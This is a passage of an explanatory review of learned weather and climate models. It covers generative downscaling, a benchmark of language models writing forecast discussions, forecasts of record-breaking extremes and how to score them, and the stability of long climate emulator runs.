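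The diffusion models also erred in the other direction. On one day, even the driest of ParamDiffusion's 1,000 maps had too much rain in the south-east. On a day of drizzle, both models produced a wider range of rain patterns than the large-scale weather seemed to justify, and on the most extreme day some maps put the heavy rain in the wrong place. These errors appear only in a day-by-day comparison that holds the large-scale weather fixed. They disappear in long-term statistics because a storm invented on one day can offset a storm missed on another.

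### Two Swiss storms

*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Lima, Koukoula and colleagues, 2026) compared a diffusion model with WRF, a widely used regional physics-based model. Both were used to refine ECMWF rain forecasts for Switzerland, made one to three weeks ahead, from a grid of roughly 15 km to one of 1 km. The test cases were a cluster of nearly stationary thunderstorms in June 2018, which set the national record for rain in ten minutes, and a rotating storm that crossed the country in June 2021.

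The diffusion model had learned only from maps of observed summer rain. To downscale a forecast, the team added noise to it until only features larger than about 200 km remained recognisable, then let the model remove the noise. Switzerland measures only about 230 km from north to south on their map, so nearly all of the finer pattern came from the model. A limit near 30 km would have kept more of the forecast, but the 200 km limit gave more realistic small-scale detail.

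The table gives skill scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average summer rain. The CRPS measures how well a forecast puts the right amount of rain at the right place and time. The other score compares the distribution of rain amounts, regardless of where and when the rain fell.

| Storm, lead time | CRPS: ECMWF ensemble | CRPS: diffusion | CRPS: WRF | Amounts: ECMWF ensemble | Amounts: diffusion | Amounts: WRF |
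|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, 1 week | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2018, 2 weeks | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 2018, 3 weeks | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 2021, 1 week | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| 2021, 2 weeks | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 2021, 3 weeks | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The diffusion model improved the rain amounts in every row but left the CRPS almost unchanged. Its maps were more realistic than the coarse forecast but hardly more accurate about how much rain would fall on a given square kilometre. They did score better on a more lenient measure that accepts rain within a 15 km window, so some of the added detail was useful.

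WRF's equations keep its detail physically consistent, but that doesn't ensure the rain is in the right place. It did best on the 2018 storm at one and three weeks but barely beat the summer average in 2021. Lima and colleagues suggest that its four-second time steps helped it follow the rapidly changing storms of 2018. With one storm of each type, its 2018 result is hard to distinguish from luck, especially as WRF's CRPS was better at three weeks than at one. Each simulation also took about 24 hours, which limited WRF to three members, chosen as the driest, middle and wettest of ECMWF's 50. The diffusion model took ten hours to train and could then produce 50 members for all three lead times in 10 to 20 minutes.

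Scoring the coarse forecast alongside the detailed one is useful here because, without the ECMWF columns, the diffusion model would appear to have added skill that was already in its input.

### Forecasts that AI writes or draws

Language models can invent weather too. For *SynopticBench*, Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026) collected 1,367,041 forecast discussions, in which US National Weather Service forecasters explain the coming weather. They paired these discussions with charts from the US global physics-based model and asked models that accept images to write a discussion from a chart.

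The usual scores for generated text compare its wording with a human text. The team added a score called SPACE, which extracts mentions of high and low pressure along with their locations:

SPACE = (1 − |share of lows in the AI's matched mentions − share in the forecaster's|) × share of all mentions that match

The first factor drops when the AI confuses highs and lows, and the second drops when it invents systems or leaves out real ones. The table shows the results for 2024–2025. BERTScore is one of the usual wording scores, and all three scores have a maximum of 1.

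| Source of the text | BERTScore | SPACE, single office | SPACE, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained further on the discussions | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2, with the chart | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, without the chart | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Random old discussion from the same office and month | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

For the country as a whole, no model beat an old discussion picked at random. Further training helped for single offices. Before that training, none of the four open models did as well there with a chart as Llama did without one. A text can evidently score points by mentioning pressure systems that are common in the region, whatever the chart shows.

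In one case, the forecaster in Columbia, South Carolina, described a ridge of high pressure, but the AI text described a trough of low pressure. SPACE gave the AI text a score of zero, while the text's wording scores were almost the same as those of a correct text about Tucson. The AI text also mentioned an inch of snow, which nobody could have read from the chart. SPACE missed this error because it checks only one kind of feature at a time.

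The prompt printed in the paper may have contributed to such errors, because it describes the chart's shading as rainfall when it actually showed temperature. If the models received that wording, some of their invented rain and snow came from a faulty input, which Rathkopf's definition excludes. SPACE can also be too harsh, because it compares the model's text with the forecaster's text and not with the weather. A model that correctly mentions a high gets zero if the forecaster mentioned no pressure system. Catching invented statements reliably would require checking every statement against the forecast data behind the chart.

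Image generators can make more basic errors. In January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map with places called "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen (2026), in *‘Whata Bod’*, reports that neither exists. An agency spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the office had used generative AI to create the base map. The forecast was for a Saturday, and the agency deleted the post the following Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. Comparing the labels with a list of Idaho place names would have revealed the mistake, though verifying the winds would not.

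## Can a model forecast weather more extreme than any it has seen?

Training fits a learned model to the weather in its data but does not determine what the model predicts for other weather. Whether it can forecast more extreme weather depends on the kind of model and on whether weather that is new to one place has already occurred elsewhere.

### Beyond the edge of the data

A decision tree sorts its training cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, and its prediction for a new case is the average of the matching group. If the hottest day in the data reached 40 °C, no such tree can forecast 41 °C, and neither can an average of many trees. Many neural networks are sums of units whose output is zero up to some point, then bends and rises in a straight line. Beyond the last bend, the network's output continues in a straight line, whether or not the real relationship does.

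Polynomials can go wrong much faster. Let x run from −1 to 1 over the training data, and suppose that a fitted polynomial differs from the truth by

error = 0.1 °C × (256x⁹ − 576x⁷ + 432x⁵ − 120x³ + 9x)

The expression in brackets stays between −1 and 1 over the training range, so the fit's error there is at most 0.1 °C. At x = 2, which is past the edge of the range by half its width, the expression equals 70,226 and the error is about 7,000 °C.

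Something like this may explain the tutorial model in the 2022 catalogue, which predicted a temperature hotter than the surface of the sun (about 5,500 °C). Its input was two standard deviations outside the training data. The values in a small sample often span about four standard deviations, so the input would have been beyond the training range by half the width of that range. McGovern and colleagues don't name the method, but it can't have been a decision tree.

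The catalogue also includes a neural network by Chase and colleagues (2021) that estimates the mass of snow in a cloud from radar measurements. A partial dependence plot shows that the network can give physically unrealistic amounts when the input is unlike the training data, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in use.

The limits of the training data are harder to identify for a global weather model. The atmosphere never repeats exactly, so every forecast starts from a new state. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but that temperature is common in the Sahara, so global training data includes many examples of it. A local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems.

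### Removing the extremes from the training data

Researchers can control what counts as new by leaving something out of the training data and then testing the model on it. Messori and colleagues summarise an early experiment of this kind by Scher and Messori (2019), who used a system of three equations that Edward Lorenz devised in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

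dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The solutions never repeat. They circle irregularly around two lobes that look like a butterfly's wings. A neural network trained on the full shape reproduced it almost perfectly, but when Scher and Messori left any part out of the training data, the network did very poorly there. The same three equations hold in the missing part, so a program that solved them would have worked there too. The network had evidently learned how the system moves in the places it was trained on, but not the equations.

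Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on FourCastNet, an early global learned model. When they trained it on data that included weaker tropical cyclones but no strong ones, it struggled to forecast storms of Category 5, the highest class on the American hurricane scale. They also trained versions that lacked strong storms from just one ocean basin. These kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, presumably because they had learned from strong storms in other basins.

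The heavy rain in Dubai in April 2024 suggests that the same thing can happen outside an experiment. It was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues (2026), as reported by Messori and colleagues, attribute this to dynamically similar events elsewhere in the training data, an effect they call translocation. Dubai is a single case, and finding similar events afterwards doesn't prove that the models relied on them. The one-basin experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled which storms the model could learn from.

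Another approach keeps the training data and changes the climate around a real storm. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated the atmospheric river that hit California's Oroville Dam in 2017 under past, present and future climates, and compared learned models with a physics-based model, MPAS-A. Two of the learned models, AFNO and SFNO, lost almost all of the future climate's effect within 24 hours. In the milder comparison with the past climate, the learned models again showed a weaker effect than MPAS-A during part of the storm, especially over land. The result covers one storm and relies on MPAS-A being right. Because the method compares a storm with an altered version of itself, a general tendency to smooth storms affects both versions and partly cancels out.

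### A global count of broken records

These experiments involve few events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested learned models on all the local records set in 2020. They counted a value as a record if it was above the highest temperature or wind speed, or below the lowest temperature, in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. That gave 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records over land. Heat records outnumbered cold ones nearly five to one because the climate has warmed.

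The learned models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which each give a single forecast. They were compared with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days of 2020, every learned model had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi also had lower temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest errors at almost every lead time, most clearly in the first few days.

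Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and when they kept only the largest record per month at each grid point. HRES also did better than the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when they used ECMWF's own analyses to identify records and calculate errors.

The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and winds that were too weak for wind records. HRES also underestimated large heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error for cold records hardly depended on the margin. Zhang and colleagues write that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap at a certain local value, which Zhang calls an implicit ceiling in the University of Geneva's *AI falls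 short in predicting weather extremes*.

The learned models also predicted too few records. HRES predicted about as many as occurred, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. A forecaster can make any model predict more records by lowering the threshold at which a forecast counts as one, but this also produces more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models across many thresholds. For any given share of records caught, a larger share of HRES's warnings were correct than of the learned models' warnings. The learned models tended to miss the same records as each other, perhaps because they were all trained on ERA5.

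The large counts overstate the amount of evidence, because a single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells. The study also left out rain, as the GraphCast test had, and did not use station measurements. The researchers still concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

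### The forecaster's dilemma

An error that grows with the size of the record looks like a ceiling, but a perfect forecast can produce it too. Suppose that an outcome is the sum of a predictable signal and unpredictable noise, which are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best possible single forecast is the signal. Since signal and noise contribute equally to the variance, an extreme outcome comes on average half from each:

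average signal when the outcome is y = y × 1 / (1 + 1) = y / 2

The perfect forecast therefore averages 1.5 when the outcome is 3, and 2 when it is 4. The shortfall grows from 1.5 to 2 without any failure to extrapolate, because days selected for their extreme outcomes are mostly days when the noise added to the signal.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a given forecast situation, raising the threshold for an extreme outcome never reduces a perfect forecast's shortfall. They add that real curves of shortfall against threshold mix many places and situations, so these curves may not follow the rule exactly.

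Statisticians call the wider problem the forecaster's dilemma. If forecasts are scored only on days with extreme outcomes, a forecaster can score better by exaggerating, because false alarms on other days don't count. The table compares the perfect forecast with two others.

| Forecast | Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | Average forecast when the outcome is 4 | Squared error when the outcome is 3 | Squared error when the outcome is 4 | Squared error over all days |
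|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 4.5 | 1 |
| The signal plus its own random noise | 1.5 | 2 | 3.75 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Twice the signal | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The doubled forecast has no shortfall and the same error at 3 as at 4, so it looks unaffected by extremes. But it predicts values above 3 on 6.7% of days, while they occur on only 1.7%. The perfect forecast predicts them too rarely, on only about 0.1% of days. We would therefore also expect a forecast of the average to predict too few records.

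The middle row is an idealised physics-based forecast, which contains one realistic version of the unpredictable part. It falls short by as much as the perfect forecast and has a larger error, even on extreme days. The dilemma alone can't explain why HRES fell short by less than the learned models. At least one of three other things must be true: HRES exaggerates, HRES contains information that the learned models lack, or the learned models are damped more than a true average would be, which is the only one of the three that could be a ceiling.

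HRES does not appear to exaggerate much, because it predicted about the right number of records. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the old record. Selecting cases this way does not reward false alarms, and HRES still performed better.

Zhang has since worked with statisticians who had reached a different conclusion. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored HRES and the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on the same records of 2022, against the same analyses. HRES tended to do best when only records that had occurred were scored. The learned models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The learned models were penalized mostly for missing records, and HRES mostly for false alarms.

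Every score in that comparison treats missed records and false alarms unequally. One score, a threshold-weighted squared error, penalises a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C receives a penalty of 1 when the temperature reaches 41 °C, but a forecast of 41 °C receives a penalty of 3 when the temperature reaches only 39 °C. This favours models that forecast fewer records, while looking only at records that occurred favours models that forecast more.

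Statistical recalibration avoids part of this problem. It replaces each forecast with the range of outcomes that usually accompanied similar forecasts from the same model, and then scores that range. The perfect forecast and the doubled one get the same score, because either can be calculated from the other. Using this method, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that learned models mostly contain more information about extremes than HRES does. In the operational comparison, GraphCast generally beat HRES on monthly records, while Pangu-Weather did so mainly for wind and low pressure.

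A hard ceiling would destroy such information, because a record broken narrowly and one broken by a wide margin would get the same forecast. The result fits better with forecasts that are too weak but still rank the days well. But it measures only potential, because the translation uses the same cases as the test. A weather service would have to work out the translation from earlier years, which by definition contain no records of this size.

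### Which version of the weather counts as true

HRES may also have an advantage on its own records because of the data used to check it. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, as the GraphCast and GenCast teams had done.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, defining records relative to 1979–2019, and checked every forecast against both data sets. The table shows the forecasts' typical (root-mean-square) errors two days ahead for events that were records in ERA5.

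| Records | HRES checked against ERA5 | GraphCast checked against ERA5 | HRES checked against the analysis | GraphCast checked against the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 K | 1.42 K | 0.87 K | 1.40 K |
| Cold | 2.51 K | 2.00 K | 1.25 K | 1.69 K |
| Wind | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For temperature, whether HRES or the AI model has the smaller error depends entirely on whether the forecasts are scored against ERA5 or the operational analysis. The rankings of Pangu-Weather and FuXi relative to HRES reverse in the same way. The reversal has little to do with extremes, because it also occurs over all days, when HRES's temperature error is 1.60 K against ERA5 but 0.96 K against the analysis. For wind, HRES does better against both data sets. It also does better at lead times of five and ten days, and when the operational analysis is used to identify the record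 events.

Many heat records appear in only one of the two data sets. On this grid, ERA5 has 7,754 for 2020 and the operational analysis has 4,102, but only 2,548 appear in both. The data sets come from different versions of ECMWF's model with different grids, so one can be systematically warmer than the other at a given place. Since the old records come from ERA5, a difference of a few tenths of a degree is enough to create or remove a new one.

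The choice of reference data also affects the results when cases are selected by forecast. When Van Velthoven and colleagues took only cases in which a learned model and HRES both predicted a heat record, the learned model had the lower error against ERA5, but HRES had the lower error against the analysis. When both predicted a wind record, each of the three learned models had a lower error than HRES against ERA5, while the results against the analysis were mixed. HRES's advantage for wind is therefore limited to predicting the strength of records that occur.

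### Scoring ensembles beyond the record

A forecast of the average can be well below the old record on a day when a record is quite possible. An ensemble can express that possibility by having some members above the record. To test this without falling into the forecaster's dilemma, a score has to cover all days but look only at the part of each forecast beyond the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by starting the integral of the ordinary CRPS at the record u:

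twCRPS = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

With an ensemble, the calculation amounts to replacing any member or outcome below the record with the record itself, then computing the ordinary score. In the next table, the record is 40 °C and a lower score is better.

| Ensemble | Score if it reaches 42 °C | Score if it reaches 37 °C |
|---|---|---|
| All members at 38 °C | 2 | 0 |
| Half at 38 °C, half at 42 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
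| All members at 42 °C | 0 | 2 |

If the two outcomes are equally likely, the second ensemble has the lowest average score, 0.5 compared with 1 for the others. Someone who looked only at record-breaking days would prefer the third. The score ignores any error below the record, so evaluators also need the ordinary CRPS.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used this score to compare four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They also moved the threshold beyond the old record in steps of the local standard deviation, which measures how much a month's extreme varies from year to year. The table shows how much the learned ensembles lowered the score for forecasts two days ahead, with ERA5 as the truth.

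| Extreme | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it | Observed cases at the deeper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18 to 34% | 55 to 62% | 28 |
| Cold | 34 to 41% | 20 to 42% | 203 |
| Wind | 16 to 19% for three models; GenCast-mini 29% worse | Three models better; GenCast-mini 37% worse | 200 |

The advantage shrinks with lead time, and at ten days it is only 2 to 10% for heat at the old record. At the deeper wind threshold, only one of the four, ArchesWeatherGen, still beats the physics-based ensemble at ten days. GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast on a coarser grid, so its poor wind results may not apply to the full model.

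The large figures for extreme heat should be interpreted cautiously. Each of the 28 cases is one grid cell at one time, so several may belong to the same heatwave. On those cases alone, the ordinary CRPS of Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherNext 2 scored better overall because of days without such heat, when the physics-based ensemble raised too many false alarms. That ensemble predicted heat beyond the deeper threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. Even with the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from days when no record was broken, compared with 54 to 58% for the other three.

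Fewer false alarms are a benefit, because people stop responding to warnings that are repeatedly wrong. But a reduction in false alarms doesn't show that a model can predict how severe an unprecedented heatwave will be. Some of the false alarms may also result from using ERA5 to set the thresholds, because the physics-based ensemble has a slightly different climate from ERA5. When the operational analysis was used as the reference, the three learned ensembles that start from ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based one on heat at the old record, although they still mostly did better at more extreme thresholds. WeatherNext 2, which starts from the operational analysis, kept its advantage.

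### Heat records checked against weather stations

A second preprint from October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues), looks only at heat but uses a finer grid and adds station measurements. It compares forecasts for 2022 from WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, up to five days ahead, and takes the operational analysis as the truth.

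Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics-based member forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to values near the observed temperature.

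Much of this difference comes from calibration. Weather services usually correct an ensemble's systematic errors before they issue a forecast. When Wessel and colleagues applied a common correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned ensembles. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the learned ones, partly because it now predicted too many records.

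With ERA5 as the truth, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble did better on the Brier score for records at midnight UTC. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations. On these, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. Both ECMWF data sets use observations from these stations, so the stations aren't fully independent, but neither learned model was trained on them directly. All the ensembles did worse against the stations than against ERA5. In about half of the records, even the learned ensembles had no member as hot as the station reading.

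Wessel and colleagues also argue that HRES did well on records because a single physics-based run isn't pulled towards the average. They point out that HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. But in the signal-and-noise example, a single run would be above the average only 50% of the time, because its random part is as likely to lower the forecast as to raise it, whatever the outcome. HRES must therefore have differed from the ensemble in some other way that brought it closer to the truth on these days. One possible difference is its finer grid, since the analysis used as the truth has the same fine grid.

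### How far the published studies support physics-based models

Messori and colleagues searched the literature on 30 October 2026 and still conclude that physics-based models generally predict records better than AI models. They excluded preprints, including both October ensemble studies, but they mention contrasting unpublished results. Only a handful of the 73 papers they reviewed deal with records, and only the one by Zhang and colleagues is a systematic global test. The conclusion on records therefore depends heavily on that test, and almost all the evidence behind the conclusion concerns models that give a single forecast.

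The case studies in the review are more mixed. During the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES locally but worse when Pasche and colleagues (2025) added up the errors over the region and period. HRES had smaller errors at short lead times, unlike in ordinary summers, but predicted the sharp cooling afterwards less well than the learned models. For the rain that broke China's hourly record in Henan in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the location and timing better than HRES but underestimated the total, even when the forecast started at the same time as the rain. The forecaster's dilemma applies to these case studies as well.

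In one published case, the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, a generative ensemble model called GenEPS gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble, though the averages of both ensembles were too cool in the northeast. This agrees with the October preprints, which cover one year each and have not yet been peer reviewed.

For local heat records a few days ahead, the direct comparisons of ensembles deserve more weight than the older comparisons of single forecasts, because the ensembles are built to predict the same thing and the station data support the result. The case for physics-based models is stronger for record wind speeds, where HRES was more accurate whichever version of the truth the forecasts were scored against. Neither finding settles whether learned models can extrapolate. A heat record in London or Paris is within the range of temperatures in a global model's training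 data, whereas the storms that FourCastNet failed to forecast were stronger than any in its training data.

Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without extreme events in the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. To test extrapolation in heat, researchers would have to remove comparable heatwaves from every region, because if they removed only the European ones, the model could still learn from those elsewhere.

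## Can a model trained on recent weather be run for decades or in a warmer climate?

The same program can forecast next week's weather and simulate the next fifty years, but the simulation is harder. The program has to keep producing plausible weather after tens of thousands of steps and respond correctly when something outside the atmosphere changes, such as the temperature of the sea. Several learned models now run for decades without breaking down. Fewer of them respond plausibly to a much warmer sea, and a stable run is no evidence that a model will do so.

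### How small errors grow over thousands of steps

A model with six-hour steps takes 1,460 of them in a year, each starting from its own previous output. Suppose that every step enlarges a small error by 1%. After n steps

error = initial error × 1.01ⁿ

If a model amplifies an error by 1% at each six-hour step, the error grows by about half over a ten-day forecast, too little to notice among the forecast's other errors. Over a year it grows by a factor of two million. The real atmosphere also amplifies small differences, but the growth stops once two states differ as much as two random days of the same season. In an unstable model the growth continues, and the winds or temperatures soon reach impossible values. A model that shrank the error by 1% at each step could run indefinitely, with almost the same ten-day score.

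Drift is a slower failure. If each six-hour step warms the air by 0.001 K too much and nothing corrects the error, the model will be 0.04 K too warm after ten days and about 1.5 K too warm after a year.

*Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (2023) traces instability to the fine scales. Neural networks tend to learn broad, smooth patterns first and fine ones late or poorly, which is called spectral bias. Training on squared error does little to correct this, because large weather systems contain most of the energy and so dominate the score. The network then predicts small eddies badly, and the errors enter its next input. Because small and large eddies interact, the errors eventually reach the large systems too. Spectral bias differs from the averaging of possible futures, because it would occur even if the next state were perfectly predictable. It may be part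 of why Pangu-Weather lost fine detail sooner than averaging can explain.

That study made two changes. It added a penalty to the training error when the fine scales were wrong, and it had the network estimate rates of change, which a standard numerical method then combined into a step forward in time. With both changes, a model of a simplified atmosphere ran for 300,000 simulated days, or about 820 years, and one trained on ERA5 ran for ten years. The penalty discourages errors at fine scales but doesn't rule them out. The numerical method has worked with neural networks in practice, but the researchers have not proved that it must.

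### What keeps current emulators stable

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, trained the single-forecast versions of their hybrid model, NeuralGCM, on chains of forecast steps covering up to three days. They added two penalties to the squared error, one for the wrong amount of energy at each wavelength and one for systematic bias, and they credit this combination with keeping the model stable for years. On a 1.4-degree grid, 35 of 37 runs completed two years, and on a 2.8-degree grid, 22 of 37 completed forty years. The published forty-year results describe only those 22 runs, so they may make the model look more realistic than it is if the others became unrealistic before they failed.

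In *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator*, Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025) reran the coarser NeuralGCM with the global average surface pressure held fixed, and all 37 runs reached 2023. Surface pressure is essentially the weight of the air above, so fixing its average stops the model from slowly gaining or losing air.

ACE2, the emulator that relied too heavily on CO2, has no equations of motion, yet all 37 of its runs from 1980 to 2022 also finished. After each step, the program corrects the network's output by removing negative rain and moisture, keeping the mass of dry air constant and balancing the moisture budget. The developers also saved many versions during training and kept the one with the lowest error in five-year averages, which would have excluded most unstable versions. In these runs, the observed sea temperature, supplied at every step,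 also keeps pulling the simulated air above it back towards reality. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) acknowledges this help, but the version it describes, which is coupled to a simplified ocean, also remained stable when the external conditions repeated every year.

Some designs shorten the chain of steps or avoid it. MD-1.5, an entry in the 2026 intercomparison of climate emulators, takes monthly steps, so it needs 480 to cover forty years, compared with 58,400 for a model that takes six-hour steps. Another entry, cBottle, is a diffusion model that draws each weather map directly from the sea temperature, so errors can't accumulate from one map to the next. This would leave consecutive maps unrelated, so for the intercomparison its developers made the random noise behind the maps change gradually, with its correlation halving every 24 hours. The maps now change smoothly, but Henn and colleagues don't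 expect the storms on them to move as real storms do.

### Slow cycles that stable models miss

High above the equator, the wind reverses from easterly to westerly and back about every 28 months. None of the 37 ACE2 runs that Baxter and colleagues examined had a regular cycle of this kind, although their winds varied by about the right amount. The NeuralGCM runs mostly got stuck with either easterly or westerly winds, often whichever they had started with. Both models also failed to reproduce a slow, roughly 150-day shift of the southern westerlies towards the pole. They did well on faster processes, such as tropical waves and the way storms push on the jet stream.

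A model trained on short forecasts may not learn the 28-month cycle, because leaving it out barely increases the training error. The wind changes by up to 40 metres per second between the two phases, but this takes about 1,700 six-hour steps, so the average change per step is only about 0.02 metres per second. ACE2 also represents the stratosphere with a single layer, which can't show the reversal moving downwards as it does in reality. Physics-based models also simulate this cycle poorly. In one of those examined, the wind reversed every six months, and even those with the right period made the cycle too weak.

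### Regional trends since 1981

*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same two models reproduce the regional warming of 1981–2014. It counts a trend as captured if ERA5's value lies within the middle 90% of a model's runs. Both models captured the rapid warming of the Arctic. They also captured the warming high above the tropics, which physics-based models exaggerate. ACE2 best matched how the warming varies with height in the northern middle latitudes, which is surprising because NeuralGCM includes equations for the flow and ACE2 does not.

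Over land the results were less even, as the table of trends in each year's hottest temperature shows.

| Region | ACE2 | NeuralGCM | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | captured | captured | captured |
| US Midwest | missed | captured | too strong |
| US Southwest | too weak | too weak | captured |

The last entry comes from the study's detailed results. The summary contradicts it, listing the drying in the Southwest among the changes that none of the models captured. Rucker and colleagues suspect that the learned models need a better representation of the land, since neither has a proper land component.

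These tests fall within the training range. NeuralGCM's training period included every year from 1981 to 2014, and ACE2's included 19 of those 34 years. The researchers also gave the models the observed sea temperature and sea ice, which probably explains much of their success in the Arctic.

### Training in one climate and testing in another

Learned parameterizations gave the earliest evidence on warmer climates, because researchers could simulate a cooler and a warmer climate and compare them. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained a set of decision trees to copy the convection scheme of a simplified global model. When they trained the trees only on the cooler climate, the model failed to reproduce the change to the warmer one, because nothing in the cooler climate resembles the warmer climate's tropics. The model did reproduce the change when they trained the trees only on the warmer climate.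 Its middle latitudes resemble the cooler climate's tropics, so the training data included examples of nearly everything the trees needed.

Decision trees can't extrapolate beyond their training data, and neural networks can fail to do so too. Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a neural network on a simulated planet covered by ocean, and it failed when the sea was 4 K warmer. After training on both climates, it worked at the temperatures in between.

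Training examples from hotter places may help a model forecast record heat in London today, but no such examples exist for the hottest and most humid regions of a warmer world.

Beucler and colleagues, in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2024), changed the inputs instead of the training data. Specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, is a poor input for a warming climate. Saturated air holds about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming, so at 4 K it holds

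1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31

times as much, and tropical values leave the training range. Relative humidity, the vapour as a share of the maximum, changes much less. The team used it in place of specific humidity and replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant rising air would be. In stored data from three atmospheric models, networks with these inputs remained accurate in climates far from the one they were trained on. Such tests are easier than a coupled run, as the unstable convection networks demonstrated, because the network's mistakes never affect its next input. The approach also needs somebody to know which quantities will stay nearly constant as the climate warms.

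Another option is to add a little data from the warmer climate. Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing*, trained emulators of the ocean surface on 4,000 days from a simulation with pre-industrial CO2. They then gave the emulators winds and air temperatures from around the time CO2 had doubled in a simulation. The emulators still followed El Niño, but made the ocean too cold almost everywhere.

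Training on forty more days of data from the doubled-CO2 simulation removed this overall cold bias, though the Southern Ocean became too warm in places. The errors shrank further with 200 days and again with 1,000. The team tested these retrained emulators on another simulation with similarly high CO2, so the result doesn't show that they would work in an even warmer climate. Nobody can observe the real ocean under doubled CO2, so the extra data must come from a physics-based model and will include that model's errors.

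### A sea warmer by 4 K

A standard experiment for climate models raises the sea temperature everywhere by the same amount and changes no other input. Physics-based models predict that the air over the sea warms by about that amount and the air over land by more. Moist air that rises over a warmer sea releases more heat as its vapour condenses, so the air higher up warms more than the surface. Winds spread this warmth over the continents. Air rising from the land is drier and gets less heat from condensation, so the land surface has to warm more than the sea surface to match the warming higher up.

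Kochkov and colleagues found that NeuralGCM reproduced some of the expected changes when the sea was 1 or 2 K warmer. They report that its response "diverges from expectations" with 4 K of warming, and that its climate drifted in the warmed runs.

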